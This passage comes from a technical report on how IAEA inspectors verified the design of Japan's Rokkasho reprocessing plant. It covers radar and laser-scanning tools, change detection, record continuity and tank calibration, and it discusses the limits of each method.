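A recheck is also less useful if workers still have access after the inspectors leave, because they can make further changes. Inspectors would leave the least time for changes if they watched the closure or sealed the entrance the same day. The final deadline was the arrival of spent fuel in the process. Safeguards at the plant started on 31 March 2006, according to *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2019), and the tests with spent fuel began that year.

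Ehinger and Johnson recommend more for later plants than inspectors had at Rokkasho. They suggest equipment for looking into important cells from outside, and either better tools for hard-to-reach places or a design that makes those places accessible. JNFL could hardly have redesigned its cells for this purpose, because the plant followed a French design that was "pretty much cast in stone", as Johnson told Cohen, in *Safeguards for Reprocessing*.

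### Hand tools

Durst and colleagues report that from 1996 to 2002, inspectors at Rokkasho used tape measures, rulers, laser distance meters, Polaroid cameras and sketch pads. A laser distance meter is a small device that sends a beam to a surface and calculates the distance from the reflected light. One person can measure across a room with it in seconds, but like a tape measure, it gives only one distance at a time. Durst and colleagues consider these tools reasonably effective for the early stages, when inspectors focused on the larger features of the buildings.

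Hand tools are much less suitable for pipework. A full record of a pipe with ten bends would need the length and direction of each of its eleven straight sections, and 200 such pipes would have 2,200 sections. In practice an inspector would probably sketch the route, measure a few important points and photograph the rest. But a photograph shows only what was visible from one position, and a colleague comparing it with the cell a year later has to find roughly the same spot. From 2002, inspectors at Rokkasho used a laser scanner for much of the measuring.

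### Instruments for concealed features

Inspectors can't check a pipe with tape measures or cameras once it is inside concrete. In 2010, Jung and colleagues, who worked for the IAEA and the European Commission's research center, described several instruments that the agency had approved for design verification "in the last few years". The laser scanner is the only one they report using at a Japanese facility. In 2009, well after tests with spent fuel had begun at Rokkasho, Durst and colleagues still listed detecting concealed pipes among the IAEA's unmet needs. Inspectors at Rokkasho therefore probably depended mainly on seeing things before builders covered them.

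Ground-penetrating radar comes closest to meeting the need. An antenna sends short pulses of radio waves into a wall or floor, and a receiver records the echoes from buried objects and from boundaries between materials. An object's depth can be calculated from the echo's delay and the wave speed. Jung and colleagues use a speed of 0.12 metres per nanosecond for a concrete beam. At that speed, an echo from a pipe 30 cm deep returns after 5 nanoseconds, because the pulse travels 60 cm in total.

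The radar's frequency determines how much detail it can show. By a common rule of thumb, the radar can distinguish two objects at different depths if they are at least a quarter of a wavelength apart. The table applies this rule to the two antenna frequencies that Jung and colleagues give for the IAEA's equipment, and to the higher frequency that produced their image of the beam.

| Frequency | Wavelength in concrete | Smallest separation in depth |
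|---|---|---|
| 250 MHz | 48 cm | 12 cm |
| 500 MHz | 24 cm | 6 cm |
| 1,500 MHz | 8 cm | 2 cm |

Higher radar frequencies give more detail but do not reach as far. Jung and colleagues give a maximum depth of 15 metres in dry sand, granite, limestone or concrete, and sometimes less than 1 metre in wet or clay soil. Cell walls are much harder to inspect than plain dry concrete because they are full of steel reinforcing bars. Metal reflects radio waves almost completely, so closely spaced bars can hide a pipe behind them, and a steel floor lining hides everything below it. A clear echo may come from a bar, a pipe or a bracket, and the inspector needs the reinforcement drawings to guess which. Bean and colleagues say the IAEA had little experience with this kind of radar in 2009. Durst and colleagues proposed spending $500,000 to develop an improved version and show that it could find process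 pipes inside concrete walls and equipment under 1 to 3 metres of soil.

Infrared cameras detect differences in surface temperature, and the IAEA's model could distinguish 0.1 °C at around 30 °C. A pipe carrying hot liquid warms the wall around it, and Jung and colleagues say that such pipes can sometimes be visible through a wall. They also show an outside wall at the end of a sunny afternoon, where the camera shows the slabs and walls behind the surface because they have warmed differently. An empty pipe at the temperature of its surroundings does not show up, so the best time to look is during a test with hot water. Insulation and thick concrete also hide pipes. Heat takes a few hours to pass through 10 cm of concrete but roughly two weeks to pass through a metre, because the time grows with the square of the thickness. Shiny steel is also hard to inspect because it reflects the warmth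 of other objects, including the inspector.

A hand-held X-ray fluorescence device can identify a metal in seconds. It directs X-rays at a surface, and the atoms there emit X-rays whose energies show which elements are present. In one test that Jung and colleagues report, a brass sample with a declared content of 59% copper and 40% zinc gave readings of 63.7% and 37.5%. That is accurate enough to recognize brass but not to tell similar brasses apart. In a cell, the method could show that a supposed water pipe was made of acid-resistant steel, which would give inspectors good reason to ask what the pipe was for. It measures only the surface, so paint or plating can make the result misleading. Portable devices also can't measure carbon, which distinguishes the low-carbon stainless steels suited to hot nitric acid from ordinary grades.

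A gamma camera can find hidden pipes by detecting radiation from their contents, so it would not work during construction, when the pipes are empty. Bean and colleagues describe a laboratory demonstration in which a gamma camera located a radioactive source inside piping.

### How inspectors can miss a connection

Inspectors may arrive too late. If a trench stays open for two weeks before contractors fill it with concrete, inspectors who visit every three months, regardless of the building schedule, have about a 15% chance of seeing it open. Monthly visits raise the chance to about 46%. JNFL improved these odds by setting up a team to coordinate with the IAEA and sending one of its experts to work at the agency in Vienna, which helped inspectors learn when each part of the site was ready. Durst and colleagues call the communication generally excellent.

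Under this arrangement, inspectors also depended on the company they were checking to tell them when to come. A dishonest operator could announce a stage a week late and blame the schedule. Construction contracts often include "hold points", where work must stop until an inspector has signed. Hold points before the most important stages would make a late announcement much less useful, but they would have been expensive on a site where crews worked around the clock. Inspectors can also come too early, when scaffolding and tarpaulins may still block their view. The laser scanning teams at Rokkasho often found cells full of both, which blocked the laser.

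Outdated drawings cause false alarms, which can lead inspectors to miss real problems. For example, if a contractor moves a pipe to make room for a cable tray and the drawing office records the change three weeks later, an inspector who visits in between will find a pipe in penetration 15 that the drawing shows in penetration 14. After dozens of such innocent cases, an inspector may start to accept the same explanation without waiting for the revised drawing, and could then accept a pipe that somebody added on purpose. Inspectors can guard against this by recording which version of the drawing they used and keeping every discrepancy open until the correction arrives.

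A harder case is a pipe that matches the drawings and has a legitimate purpose. An inspector who traces the drain from tank A to tank C will find what the operator declared. The same is true of recycle lines, which return solution to an earlier stage when a batch has not separated properly. Tracing cannot show how the operator will use such a pipe in ten years, so the IAEA has to rely on a seal or a gauge to monitor its use. Ehinger and Johnson also recommend that designers keep recycling routes few and easy to follow, and clearly separate the areas for handling waste.

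Finally, there may not be enough inspectors to do the work. Bean and colleagues put the number of designated IAEA inspectors at about 250 in 2009, to cover 949 facilities. Durst and colleagues estimated that about 30 of those facilities were under construction or starting up. If two inspectors need half an hour to trace a pipe, 300 pipes take 300 person-hours, or nearly 38 days of one person's time. A team of four that comes for three days each month would need more than three months to finish, and builders would be covering pipes throughout. This is one reason Rokkasho's inspectors had to choose which pipe runs were critical.

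### Whether inspectors found an undeclared route

Neither Durst and colleagues nor Ehinger and Johnson report an undeclared route in their accounts of the construction checks at Rokkasho. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019), the IAEA found no indication in 2003 of diversion of safeguarded nuclear material, or of undeclared nuclear material or activities, in Japan as a whole, and it has repeated this conclusion since.

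These conclusions provide little information about the pipes in a particular cell. The IAEA bases them on all its information about the country and does not publish a list of the connections it has checked. The 2003 conclusion could not have reflected misuse of Rokkasho's process cells, because no spent fuel went through them until 2006.

The lack of any report is stronger evidence against a serious, unresolved discovery than against minor ones. If inspectors had found a hidden plutonium line that Japan could not explain, the IAEA would have struggled to keep reaching the same conclusion each year. But an unlisted drain that JNFL removed, or added to the drawings, within a month could easily have stayed in the inspection files, because the IAEA treats most of what it learns at a plant as confidential. If inspectors missed a route, no report would mention it either.

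The authors were also close to the work. Johnson spent 25 years at the IAEA, and Ehinger co-wrote both her accounts and the report by Durst and colleagues, so the sources are not independent of one another. The authors are still fairly candid. They admit the failures of continuity and describe an expensive design fault in the tank that measures the dissolved fuel, which was found only when the plant's systems were being tested.

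## Recording the cells and detecting later changes

In the imaginary three-tank cell, an inspector traces the drain from tank A in March, and contractors close the cell in September. The March check can't rule out a branch that a welder adds to the drain in June, so the IAEA also needs evidence covering the months in between.

Inspectors could have protected their findings by sealing each cell at Rokkasho after checking it, but crews still had to enter to weld, paint and test. The alternative is to record the cell in enough detail in March that a comparison in September would reveal the branch. Sketches and Polaroid photographs seldom contain that much detail.

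The IAEA's project office for the plant therefore asked the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) in Ispra, Italy, for a better recording tool. The JRC took a commercial laser scanner made by Zoller and Fröhlich and added software to build models from the scans and compare them. The system is called the 3D laser range finder. Surveyors use similar scanners on ordinary buildings. Mettenleiter (2018), in *3D laserscanning for engineering and architectural heritage conservation*, describes two conservation projects that used one of the company's scanners with a color camera.

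### Building a reference model

The scanner stands on a tripod and sweeps an infrared beam around the room. For each reflection, it stores the beam's direction and the distance to the surface, which together locate one point in space. If the beam points 30° to the right of straight ahead and hits a pipe 6 metres away at the scanner's own height, the pipe is 5.2 metres forward and 3 metres to the right. Millions of these points outline every surface the beam reaches. Durst and colleagues say a scan typically took less than five minutes and gave dimensions to within about 1 mm.

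A crowded cell needs several scans because the scanner's beam can't pass through steel. A tank 2 metres wide and 4 metres from the scanner hides a strip 5 metres wide on a wall 10 metres away, and the drain from tank A could easily be in that strip. Inspectors therefore scanned from several corners of the cell. In the most crowded cells, some surfaces stayed hidden from every position.

The next step is to merge the scans. Each scan measures positions relative to where the scanner stood and which way it faced, so the scans have to be rotated and shifted until the surfaces they share coincide. Even an error of 0.1° in the rotation misplaces a point 10 metres away by 17 mm. Inspectors at Rokkasho found merging harder than they had expected. They struggled to interpret a scan or fit it to the others unless they had carefully noted where the scanner stood, and they needed JNFL's installation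 drawings to help.

The merged result is the reference model. Jung and colleagues recommend making it under the best possible conditions, with fine resolution and little noise, because every later comparison depends on it. Resolution depends on distance as well as the instrument. Neighbouring beams 0.05° apart produce points about 9 mm apart on a wall 10 metres away and 44 mm apart on a wall 50 metres away. A sampling line 10 mm wide would show up clearly at 10 metres but only as scattered points at 50 metres.

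Inspectors then check the model against the declared design, using the operator's computer model of the cell, if there is one, or engineering drawings. At Rokkasho, they made these comparisons by eye in their site office. Inspectors can also measure pipe diameters, tank heights and hard-to-reach distances in the scan, without climbing around the cell.

This check has to be thorough because the later steps reveal only changes. If the undeclared branch is already in place when inspectors make the reference model, and nobody notices it, the software won't flag it because every later scan will match the model. But the branch will at least be in the record, so another inspector could find it years later, which wouldn't be possible with a sketch that left it out.

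### Finding what has changed

To recheck a cell, inspectors scan it again. They can put the scanner in a different place, or even use a different type of scanner. The software aligns the new scan with the reference model and makes a map of displacements, which shows how far each part of the new scan is from the old surface. An unchanged wall has values close to zero, while a new pipe 20 cm in front of it has values of about 20 cm. The inspector chooses a threshold, and the software colors everything beyond it red and can log the location and size of each changed area.

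Random scan errors limit how small the threshold can be. If the errors in each scan have a standard deviation of 1 mm, the difference between two scans has a standard deviation of about 1.4 mm. The table shows what would happen with 10 million points in a cell where nothing had moved, assuming perfect alignment.

| Threshold | Unchanged points marked as changed |
|---|---|
| 2 mm | about 1,570,000 |
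| 3 mm | about 340,000 |
| 5 mm | about 4,000 |
| 10 mm | none |

Bean and colleagues say the software could detect displacements of millimetres, while Durst and colleagues give a tolerance of 1 cm or less for highlighting changes, although single dimensions were accurate to 1 mm. Averaging explains this apparent disagreement about the instrument's sensitivity, because many neighbouring points together can reveal a shift of a few millimetres in a large tank. It helps less with a thin object, which few points hit. At a threshold of 1 cm, a tube 6 mm wide clamped flat against a wall might escape notice, but the software would highlight the same tube in red if it were on brackets 5 cm from the wall.

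Software can also miss a removed object if it compares only the new scan's points with the reference model's surfaces. Suppose a builder takes away a pipe that ran in front of a wall. The new scan shows bare wall, and if the reference model already included that part of the wall from another angle, the distance between the two surfaces is zero. Comparing in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the new scan, would find the removal.

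Many red areas have innocent causes, such as scaffolding, a cable tray that JNFL has declared, or a surface that was hidden during the first scan. The inspector has to investigate each area and record the explanation. The software speeds this up by showing where to look, but someone who can read a piping diagram still has to decide whether a new pipe matters.

### How the instrument measured distance

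Bean and colleagues write that the instrument calculated distance from the Doppler shift of the reflected beam, which is almost certainly a mistake. A Doppler shift is a change in a wave's frequency caused by motion, and it is used to measure speed. Pipes and tanks don't move, so the shift would be zero whether a pipe was 2 metres away or 20. Durst and colleagues, in a fuller report of the same workshop, refer to the "time correlated reflection" of the beam, which is a plausible way to measure distance.

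Light travels 10 metres and back in about 67 nanoseconds. A scanner that timed single pulses would need to resolve differences of less than 7 trillionths of a second to measure distance to the nearest millimetre. Many industrial scanners instead vary the beam's brightness in a regular wave and measure how far the returning wave lags behind the outgoing one. If the brightness varies 50 million times a second, the lag goes through a full cycle for every 3 metres of distance, so 1 mm corresponds to 1/3,000 of a cycle.

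The lag alone is ambiguous, because surfaces at 1 metre and 4 metres produce the same value. A second, slower wave can distinguish them. If it varies 3 million times a second, the lag repeats only every 50 metres, so the scanner could measure distances up to 50 metres without ambiguity. The instrument's range was 50 metres at first and later 80 metres, and limits like these would fit such a design. The scanner therefore most likely used this method, though the descriptions of its use at Rokkasho don't confirm it.

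### Use at Rokkasho

The sources also disagree about dates. Bean and colleagues say the IAEA demonstrated the instrument at Rokkasho from 2002 to 2006. Durst and colleagues give "2002 onward" in one place and 2003 to the present in another. A likely explanation for the different start dates is that the JRC had a prototype in 2002 and a first standard model, the Mark I, in 2003. The end dates may differ because spent fuel entered the process in 2006, which ended scanning in the most important cells, but the instrument stayed at the plant.

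While the scanning system was in use, it changed the inspectors' routine. They spent their time in the cells collecting scans and did most of the checking on a computer workstation in the office. This suited a building site where access was limited and crews were waiting to get back in. But inspectors might not discover a missing or badly placed scan until after they had left the cell.

The Mark I was heavy and needed a 16 kg battery, and its laptop had trouble starting and connecting. The JRC and the manufacturer addressed these problems in the Mark II of 2008, too late for Rokkasho's main construction checks. In 2009 the IAEA still had only three units, all Mark I, and one stayed permanently at Rokkasho, leaving two for the rest of the world. About 40 of the agency's roughly 250 inspectors had learned to use the instrument, and about 10 of them had since left.

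Equipment costs only partly explain this. Durst and colleagues estimated that three more units would cost $600,000 and that upgrading the existing three would cost $150,000. They also note that the scans are sensitive because they are almost as detailed as photographs and include proprietary design features. At Rokkasho, the operator and the Japanese authorities made sure inspectors did not take the workstation's hard disk to Vienna. Other operators may be reluctant to allow such detailed records at all.

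The figures for range, accuracy and staffing come from the 2009 American workshop, whose participants included people from the JRC, which had built the tool. They don't include how many cells inspectors scanned, how many changes they found or how often the software missed one. The most likely sources for such results are two conference papers that Jung and colleagues cite, a 2003 paper by Gonçalves, Sequeira and others on the scanner and a 2006 paper by Agboraw, Johnson and others on the IAEA's experience with it at Rokkasho.

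### Surfaces only, and only before contamination

The scanner records only visible surfaces. It can't show a pipe inside concrete or under insulation, or the internal structure of a tank. Inspectors at Rokkasho still had to look inside the tanks, with cameras and sketch pads. A scan also can't show whether a valve leaks or a pipe is blocked.

These limits make the order of the scans important. Suppose contractors cover a pipe with insulation in April. A scan from September shows only the insulation, so inspectors need a scan from before April to know what is underneath, and some reason to believe that nobody opened the insulation between the two scans. For surfaces that remain visible, the last scan before closure is more useful than all the earlier ones, because a temporary pipe installed and removed during construction could not have carried plutonium when there was none in the plant.

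After spent fuel had passed through the process, inspectors could no longer take the scanner into the affected areas. In 2009, Ehinger and Johnson listed a version that could enter those areas as a "pending need", and they repeated the point in 2010. Without one, inspectors have no newer scans to compare with the reference models of those cells, which show how they looked before 2006.

A robot could carry a scanner where people can't go. *Development of Remote Controlled Plant Data Acquisition System (REDAS)* describes a small mobile robot with a television camera and a laser range finder, which the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute developed from 1992 for its own reprocessing test facility. The institute wanted to measure high-radiation rooms before dismantling them. The reported 3D measurements were made in a mock-up, which is much easier to measure than a real cell.

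In 2001 Idaho National Laboratory in the United States sent a remotely controlled robot to map radiation in an area that had been closed to people for many years. Durst and colleagues call this a success in terms of radiation exposure, time and money. But communication with the robot sometimes failed, its position data were not accurate enough, and staff had to enter the area after all. At Rokkasho a robot would also need an entrance and a clear path between the tanks. Designers can provide both fairly easily in a new plant, but adding them to a closed and contaminated cell could mean cutting through a wall that inspectors are trying to keep intact.

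### Adding a gamma camera

The laser scanner records only visible surfaces, so researchers at two American laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley, tried adding a gamma-ray camera. Many radioactive materials emit gamma rays, which pass easily through thin steel pipe. A pipe carrying dissolved spent fuel through a room that should contain only water lines would then stand out on the laser model.

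An ordinary lens can't focus gamma rays, so the camera uses the way they scatter. A ray hits an electron in one part of the detector, loses some energy and flies off at an angle into another part, which absorbs the rest. The angle θ follows from the energy before the collision, E, and after it, E′, both in kiloelectronvolts:

cos θ = 1 − 511 × (1/E′ − 1/E)

Cesium-137, a common fission product, emits gamma rays of 662 keV. If one of them loses 200 keV in the first collision, it keeps 462 keV and is deflected by about 48°. The camera also records where the two collisions happened, and the line through them gives the direction of the scattered ray. The source must lie somewhere on a cone at 48° to that line. One ray isn't enough to tell where on the cone, but the cones from many rays cross at the source. The laser scan adds the distance to each surface, which helps assign the radiation to a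 particular pipe.

In their demonstration, the researchers hid a 1-metre-long source of europium-152 to represent an undeclared process pipe, and the instrument detected it. But Durst and colleagues describe the setting as a wide open laboratory, with little to block the rays or confuse the image. A measurement took between 30 minutes and several hours, compared with 3 to 5 minutes for a laser scan, and the detector was bulky because it needed cryogenic cooling. They estimated that the combined instrument would cost about $500,000, and that developing it and testing it in realistic conditions would cost a further $500,000.

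The method is useless on the empty pipes of a plant under construction, and it suits only some places in a running one. In an operating cell, radiation from the declared pipes could mask radiation from a hidden one. Measuring from outside the cell doesn't work either, because only about one in 50 million of cesium's gamma rays would pass straight through a metre of ordinary concrete. The method would probably work best in corridors and service rooms, where any strong source in a pipe would be suspicious. Even there, purified plutonium would be harder to find than dissolved fuel because most of its gamma rays are weak and easy to shield.

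### Scanning at Onkalo

The longest published experience with this kind of record comes from Onkalo, Finland's underground disposal facility for spent nuclear fuel. *A Decade of 3D Laser Scanning for Design Information Verification* (Sanchez-Belenguer, Wolfart and colleagues, 2025) reports that inspectors have used laser scanning there since 2014. After workers excavate a section of tunnel, inspectors scan it with a precise scanner on a fixed stand and add the result to a reference model. For later checks, they use a mobile scanner and compare its data with the model.

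Mobile scanning is much faster than scanning from fixed positions. For example, scanning a kilometre of tunnel every 10 metres, at five minutes per scan, would take more than eight hours, not counting the time to move the equipment. Someone walking at 1 metre a second with a mobile scanner would cover the same distance in about 17 minutes. Mobile scans are usually less precise, which matters little when looking for an undeclared side tunnel but would matter more when looking for a narrow tube in a cell.

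Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues all work for the organizations that developed the method and carry out the inspections (the JRC, the European Commission's energy department and the IAEA), so their account is not independent. Still, keeping one model up to date for ten years, through many stages of excavation, is good evidence that inspectors can do this work routinely.

It is weaker evidence about Rokkasho's cells, because a tunnel is a simple shape with few objects in it, and inspectors can walk through it again while it remains open to correct a poor scan or settle a doubtful result. At Rokkasho, they most needed that opportunity in the cells that would be closed. Onkalo's tunnels will present a similar problem when the operator fills them after placing the fuel, because the last scan will then be the final record of what was there.

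### Gaps in continuity and changes of staff

Ehinger and Johnson admit that continuity of knowledge was not always maintained. A lapse is less serious if inspectors scanned the cell again afterward, before closure. Even if they had lost track of it for two months, a match with the reference model would restore confidence in its visible surfaces. Without that scan, the IAEA would have only a finding from before the gap.

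The random rechecks before closure would have included a cell with a known gap only by chance. Rechecking every such cell and a random sample of the others would have been better, and inspectors may have done so.

Once spent fuel had contaminated the cells, the radiation also made them harder to alter. JNFL could clean a cell and send in workers, or use remote tools, but either would take time and be difficult to hide from inspectors at the plant. This protection is weaker outside the cell walls, where people can work normally and where many of the pipes, valves and cables end.

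The other kind of continuity is among the people who did the work. The project head changed repeatedly, and according to Ehinger and Johnson, the final team included consultants, contractors, interns and experts on loan from governments. Many of them would have left when their assignments ended. After an inspector leaves, a scan can still show the shape of a pipe, but not why the inspector thought it mattered or what they suspected but never wrote down.

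### Keeping the record usable

A useful record therefore has to connect the scan, the scanner's position, the drawing version, and the inspector's questions and their answers. The IAEA had software developed to store and retrieve the plant's design information and verification results. Ehinger and Johnson call it a significant improvement on past practice but say it needed further refinement. They don't explain what needed refining.

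The material was kept in different places, which likely made it harder to use. Scans and detailed drawings had to stay at Rokkasho, while inspectors' questions and reports usually go into a database kept by the IAEA's safeguards department. The bare-cell stage is recorded mainly in sketches and Polaroids, because in many parts of the plant it ended before the scanner arrived. Durst and colleagues recommended scanning old photographs like these so that software could compare them with new ones. They estimated that a trial at three facilities would cost $50,000. The software worked well in a demonstration with an enrichment plant, but the "changed" photograph was a digitally edited copy of the original. Two real photographs taken ten years apart, from slightly different positions and in different lighting, would be a much harder test.

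Durst and colleagues also discussed combining drawings, photographs and notes in a virtual model that inspectors could walk through on a laptop. This could be especially useful for closed cells, because a new inspector could look around a room that nobody has entered for twenty years and read a predecessor's comments on each pipe. But building the model takes extra days on site, and an error in the drawings can look as convincing in the model as a correct measurement.

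The stored files, like the drawings, need protection against substitution. Seals make it harder to swap a reference model for one that includes an added pipe, but the company under inspection owns the building where the files are kept. The IAEA could also compute a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and keep the codes in Vienna. A hash doesn't reveal the design, so it should be easier for Japan to accept than a copy of the scan. Inspectors could use the hash to prove that a file had been altered but not to restore the original, so they would still need a sealed backup.

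### Safety modifications since 2011

The IAEA has to keep the record current as well as intact. According to Durst and colleagues, the agency re-verifies a plant's design information at least once a year, usually during the annual inventory check. Changes in the plant's capacity or stage of life can trigger further checks. These visits cover only a limited number of objectives, and the agency's manual states that such a check "is not a complete verification".

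The safety work at Rokkasho after the Fukushima accident has been a much larger task than an annual update. Some of it, such as steel netting against tornado debris, has little to do with plutonium and matters to inspectors mainly if it hides something or blocks a camera. But a new connection to old process equipment can matter a great deal. As a hypothetical example, suppose JNFL adds an emergency water line to tank A. A line that feeds only a cooling jacket around the tank never touches the solution, but one that enters the tank could be used to siphon solution out, like the acid line discussed earlier.

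For each important change, inspectors would ideally study the new drawings, scan the area before work starts, watch the critical connections being made and scan again afterwards. Comparing the new scan with the old model would show everything that has changed, and comparing it with the new drawings would show whether the changes were declared. After years of building work, the comparison with the old model could show large parts of a room as changed, and an undeclared pipe would be easier to hide among dozens of legitimate ones.

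Little is public about how the IAEA has handled this. The detailed accounts by Durst and colleagues, Jung and colleagues, and Johnson and Ehinger date from 2009 or 2010, before the accident. Since then, the IAEA appears not to have published which modified parts of Rokkasho it has rechecked or what tools it used. It usually keeps such details confidential, so it may still have checked them thoroughly.

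Inspectors could examine much of the new work with existing methods. A fixed scanner can record new pipes in rooms that people can still enter. The JRC had also developed a larger, vehicle-mounted scanner for the grounds, which can map trenches and connections between buildings. New lines that pass into a contaminated cell are harder to examine. Inspectors can follow them to the outer face of the wall, but for the last few metres they have to rely on drawings, any remote cameras that JNFL can provide, and tests of how the connected equipment behaves.

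## Calibrating and testing the tanks

A laser scan can confirm that a tank is where the drawing shows it, but can't measure how much solution is inside. Once the plant is running, the operator and the inspectors have to measure the liquid's level from outside the cell and convert it to a volume. In vessel calibration, they determine how level relates to volume by adding known amounts of liquid to a tank and recording the level after each addition. The IAEA took part in this work at Rokkasho as a form of design verification.

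### Why a drawing is not enough

If a tank were an empty box with straight walls, the volume of liquid would be the floor area times the level. A real process tank may have a sloping bottom, and pipes, cooling coils and mixing equipment take up space inside it. The general relation appears in ISO's *Nuclear fuel technology* (2007), the international standard for this work:

V(H) = ∫ A(h) dh, from the lowest point of the tank up to the level H

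Here A(h), the free area at height h, is the tank's cross-section minus the area that the equipment occupies. An engineer could estimate A(h) from the drawings, but ISO considers the result too inaccurate for safeguards.

Even small differences between the drawing and the tank matter. Suppose a round tank has a free cross-sectional area of 10 square metres and is filled to 3 metres with a solution containing 2.5 grams of plutonium per litre. According to the drawing, it holds 30,000 litres, or 75 kg of plutonium. If the fabricator made the tank 5 mm wider than drawn, it holds another 84 litres at the same level, and the accounts understate the plutonium in every full batch by about 210 grams. If a vertical pipe 10 cm wide is missing from the drawing, the tank holds 24 litres less than calculated, and the accounts overstate the plutonium.

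Tilt matters because the gauge measures the level at only one spot. If the tank leans by a tenth of a degree and the gauge is 1.5 metres from the center, the liquid there can be 2.6 mm deeper or shallower than in the middle, an error of 26 litres. Calibrating the tank after installation accounts for all these effects at once, because the liquid fills the tank as built.

Inspectors can also use the results to check the inside of the tank. Adding 300 litres to the invented tank should raise the level by 30 mm. If it rises by 31 mm at some height, something there is taking up about 0.3 square metres of the cross-section, and inspectors can check whether the drawing shows it. If it rises by less than 30 mm, liquid may be running into a connected space.

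### Measuring the level with air

Rokkasho's main process tanks have dip tubes, narrow pipes that run from outside the radioactive cell down into the liquid. Air flows slowly through the tube until bubbles leave its tip. The air in the tube then has the same pressure as the liquid at the tip. A gauge in an accessible room can measure this pressure, so the gauge and its electronics can stay outside the cell. Another tube ends above the liquid, and the gauge measures the pressure difference between the two tubes so that the air pressure in the tank doesn't affect the result.

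The pressure depends on the depth of liquid above the tip:

pressure = density × gravity × height

Suppose the solution in the invented tank has a density of 1,400 kg per cubic metre. At a level of 3 metres, the pressure is 1,400 × 9.81 × 3, or about 41,200 pascals. If the gauge reads 100 pascals too high, the calculated level is too high by 100 / (1,400 × 9.81) metres, or about 7 mm. Over the tank's cross-section of 10 square metres, that adds about 73 litres to the calculated volume. At 2.5 grams of plutonium per litre, the operator would record about 180 grams that isn't there.

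The operator calculates how much solution left the tank by subtracting the volume that remains afterwards, known as the heel, from the volume when the tank was full. An error of 100 pascals largely cancels if it affects both readings, but if it affects only the full-tank reading, it does not cancel, and it adds up if it recurs. A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year would fill this tank about 107 times, so the recorded input for the year would be wrong by about 19 kg, more than two significant quantities. If the errors varied at random from batch to batch, they would typically add up to only about 2 kg, so a calibration mistake is more dangerous than an unsteady gauge.

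The formula also requires the density, which changes with temperature and with the amount of plutonium and acid in the solution. A third dip tube, whose tip is a known distance above the tip of the longest one, can provide it. The difference in pressure between these two tubes depends only on the density and that distance, as the Japan Atomic Energy Agency explains in a short account of its own tanks. If the tips are 20 cm apart and the pressures differ by 2,747 pascals, the density is 2,747 / (9.81 × 0.2), or 1,400 kg per cubic metre. Because this pressure difference is so small, an error of 2 pascals changes the density by 0.07%, but the same error changes the pressure of the full tank, used for the level reading, by only 0.005%.

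The gauges have improved greatly since the IAEA's first inspections of a reprocessing plant, at West Valley in New York State in 1969. Ehinger and Johnson say volume measurements there relied on water manometers, which show pressure as the height of a column of water. The United States later convened a program at Tokai to help the IAEA, and that program recommended much more accurate electronic gauges. ISO says a gauge for safeguards should generally resolve differences of 1 to 2 pascals or less. In the invented tank, 2 pascals correspond to about 1.5 litres.

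### A calibration pass

In 1982, inspectors attended a tank calibration at a plutonium conversion facility next to the Tokai plant. *Volume Measurement System for Plutonium Nitrate Solution and its Uncertainty* (Hosoma, 2010) describes it in detail. The tank was ring-shaped and held 300 litres at its normal level.

The staff first removed the liquid left over from earlier tests. They and the inspectors then looked through a hole in the top of the tank to check that it was empty. The staff had prepared about 350 litres of purified water the day before so that its temperature could settle. They set the valves on the connected pipes to their normal positions, because the pipes inside the tank also hold some liquid. They also turned off the air that stirred the tank.

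For each addition, they weighed a pot of water, pumped some of the water into the tank and weighed the pot again. They calculated the added volume by dividing the loss in weight by the density of water at the measured temperature. They wetted the feed line beforehand so that the first addition would not lose a few drops to a dry pipe. They disconnected the pump's cable and hose for every weighing, because a cable hanging from a support slightly changes the scale's reading. After each addition, they waited for the last drops to run down the sloping bottom before reading the pressures and the temperature. They continued until the water was above the normal level, and did the whole procedure three times.

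The staff fitted a set of equations to the resulting pairs of levels and volumes. They needed several because the free area changed at certain heights, and they compared those heights with the tank's drawings. At the normal level, the fitted volume was within 0.04 litres of the measurements, or about 0.013%.

A larger tank needs larger additions. The measuring vessel, which ISO calls a prover, can be a container on a scale, like the pot at Tokai, or a container that delivers a fixed volume. ISO recommends at least 50 additions in a pass of roughly 12 hours. For the invented 30,000-litre tank, 50 additions means adding 600 litres about every 14 minutes. Each addition raises the level by 60 mm, so a flange or bracket only 20 mm high would be hard to locate. Repeating the pass with additions that end at different levels gives readings at some of the levels in between.

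The pass relates level to volume for clean water at room temperature, but in operation the tank contains warm plutonium solution. Hosoma estimated how much this and other differences would distort the volume measurements at the Tokai facility if uncorrected. The last column of the table applies the same percentages to Rokkasho's maximum output, for scale.

| Source of error | Size at the Tokai facility | Same share of 8,000 kg |
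|---|---|---|
| Solution at different temperatures in the tank and the laboratory (6 °C) | 0.42% | 34 kg |
| Weight of the air in the tubes, with the gauge 11 m above the tank | 0.13% | 10 kg |
| Tank 16 °C warmer than during calibration | 0.08% | 6 kg |
| Bubbles forming differently in plutonium solution and in water | 0.05% | 4 kg |

The operator corrected for the first two from the start. The other two partly cancel, because the warmer tank makes the measured volume too small and the bubbles make it too large.

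Bubbles also made the pressure fluctuate, briefly raising it by 10 to 60 pascals about once a second. The staff reduced this fluctuation to about 1 pascal by passing the air through a fine needle into a one-litre container and averaging the readings over several seconds.

Hosoma concludes that over fifteen years the facility kept the systematic part of its volume uncertainty below 0.1% and the random part below 0.15%, half the internationally accepted targets of 0.2% and 0.3%. Hosoma worked for the organization that ran the facility, but the facility shared its calibration results with inspectors. The main limitation is that the tank was small and carefully designed, with every pipe entering from the top. The same accuracy would be harder to achieve in a large tank full of equipment.

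### Three levels of inspection at Rokkasho

JNFL had to calibrate hundreds of vessels. After studying the design information, the IAEA concluded that just under 100 mattered for safeguards. It then sorted those into tiers by importance, much as it had ranked the plant's pipes and other features. The table shows what Ehinger and Johnson report about each tier. It also lists the kinds of error that the checks at that tier can find or miss.

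| Tier | What inspectors did | What this can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less important | Took JNFL's data and calculated their own equations | Mistakes in JNFL's calculations, data that don't fit together | False data that are consistent |
| More important | Watched at least one pass and recorded the data themselves | Altered readings, mistakes in the procedure | A disturbance during that pass, a faulty measuring vessel |
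| Most important | Fully inspected three passes | Passes that disagree with one another | An error that is the same in all three |

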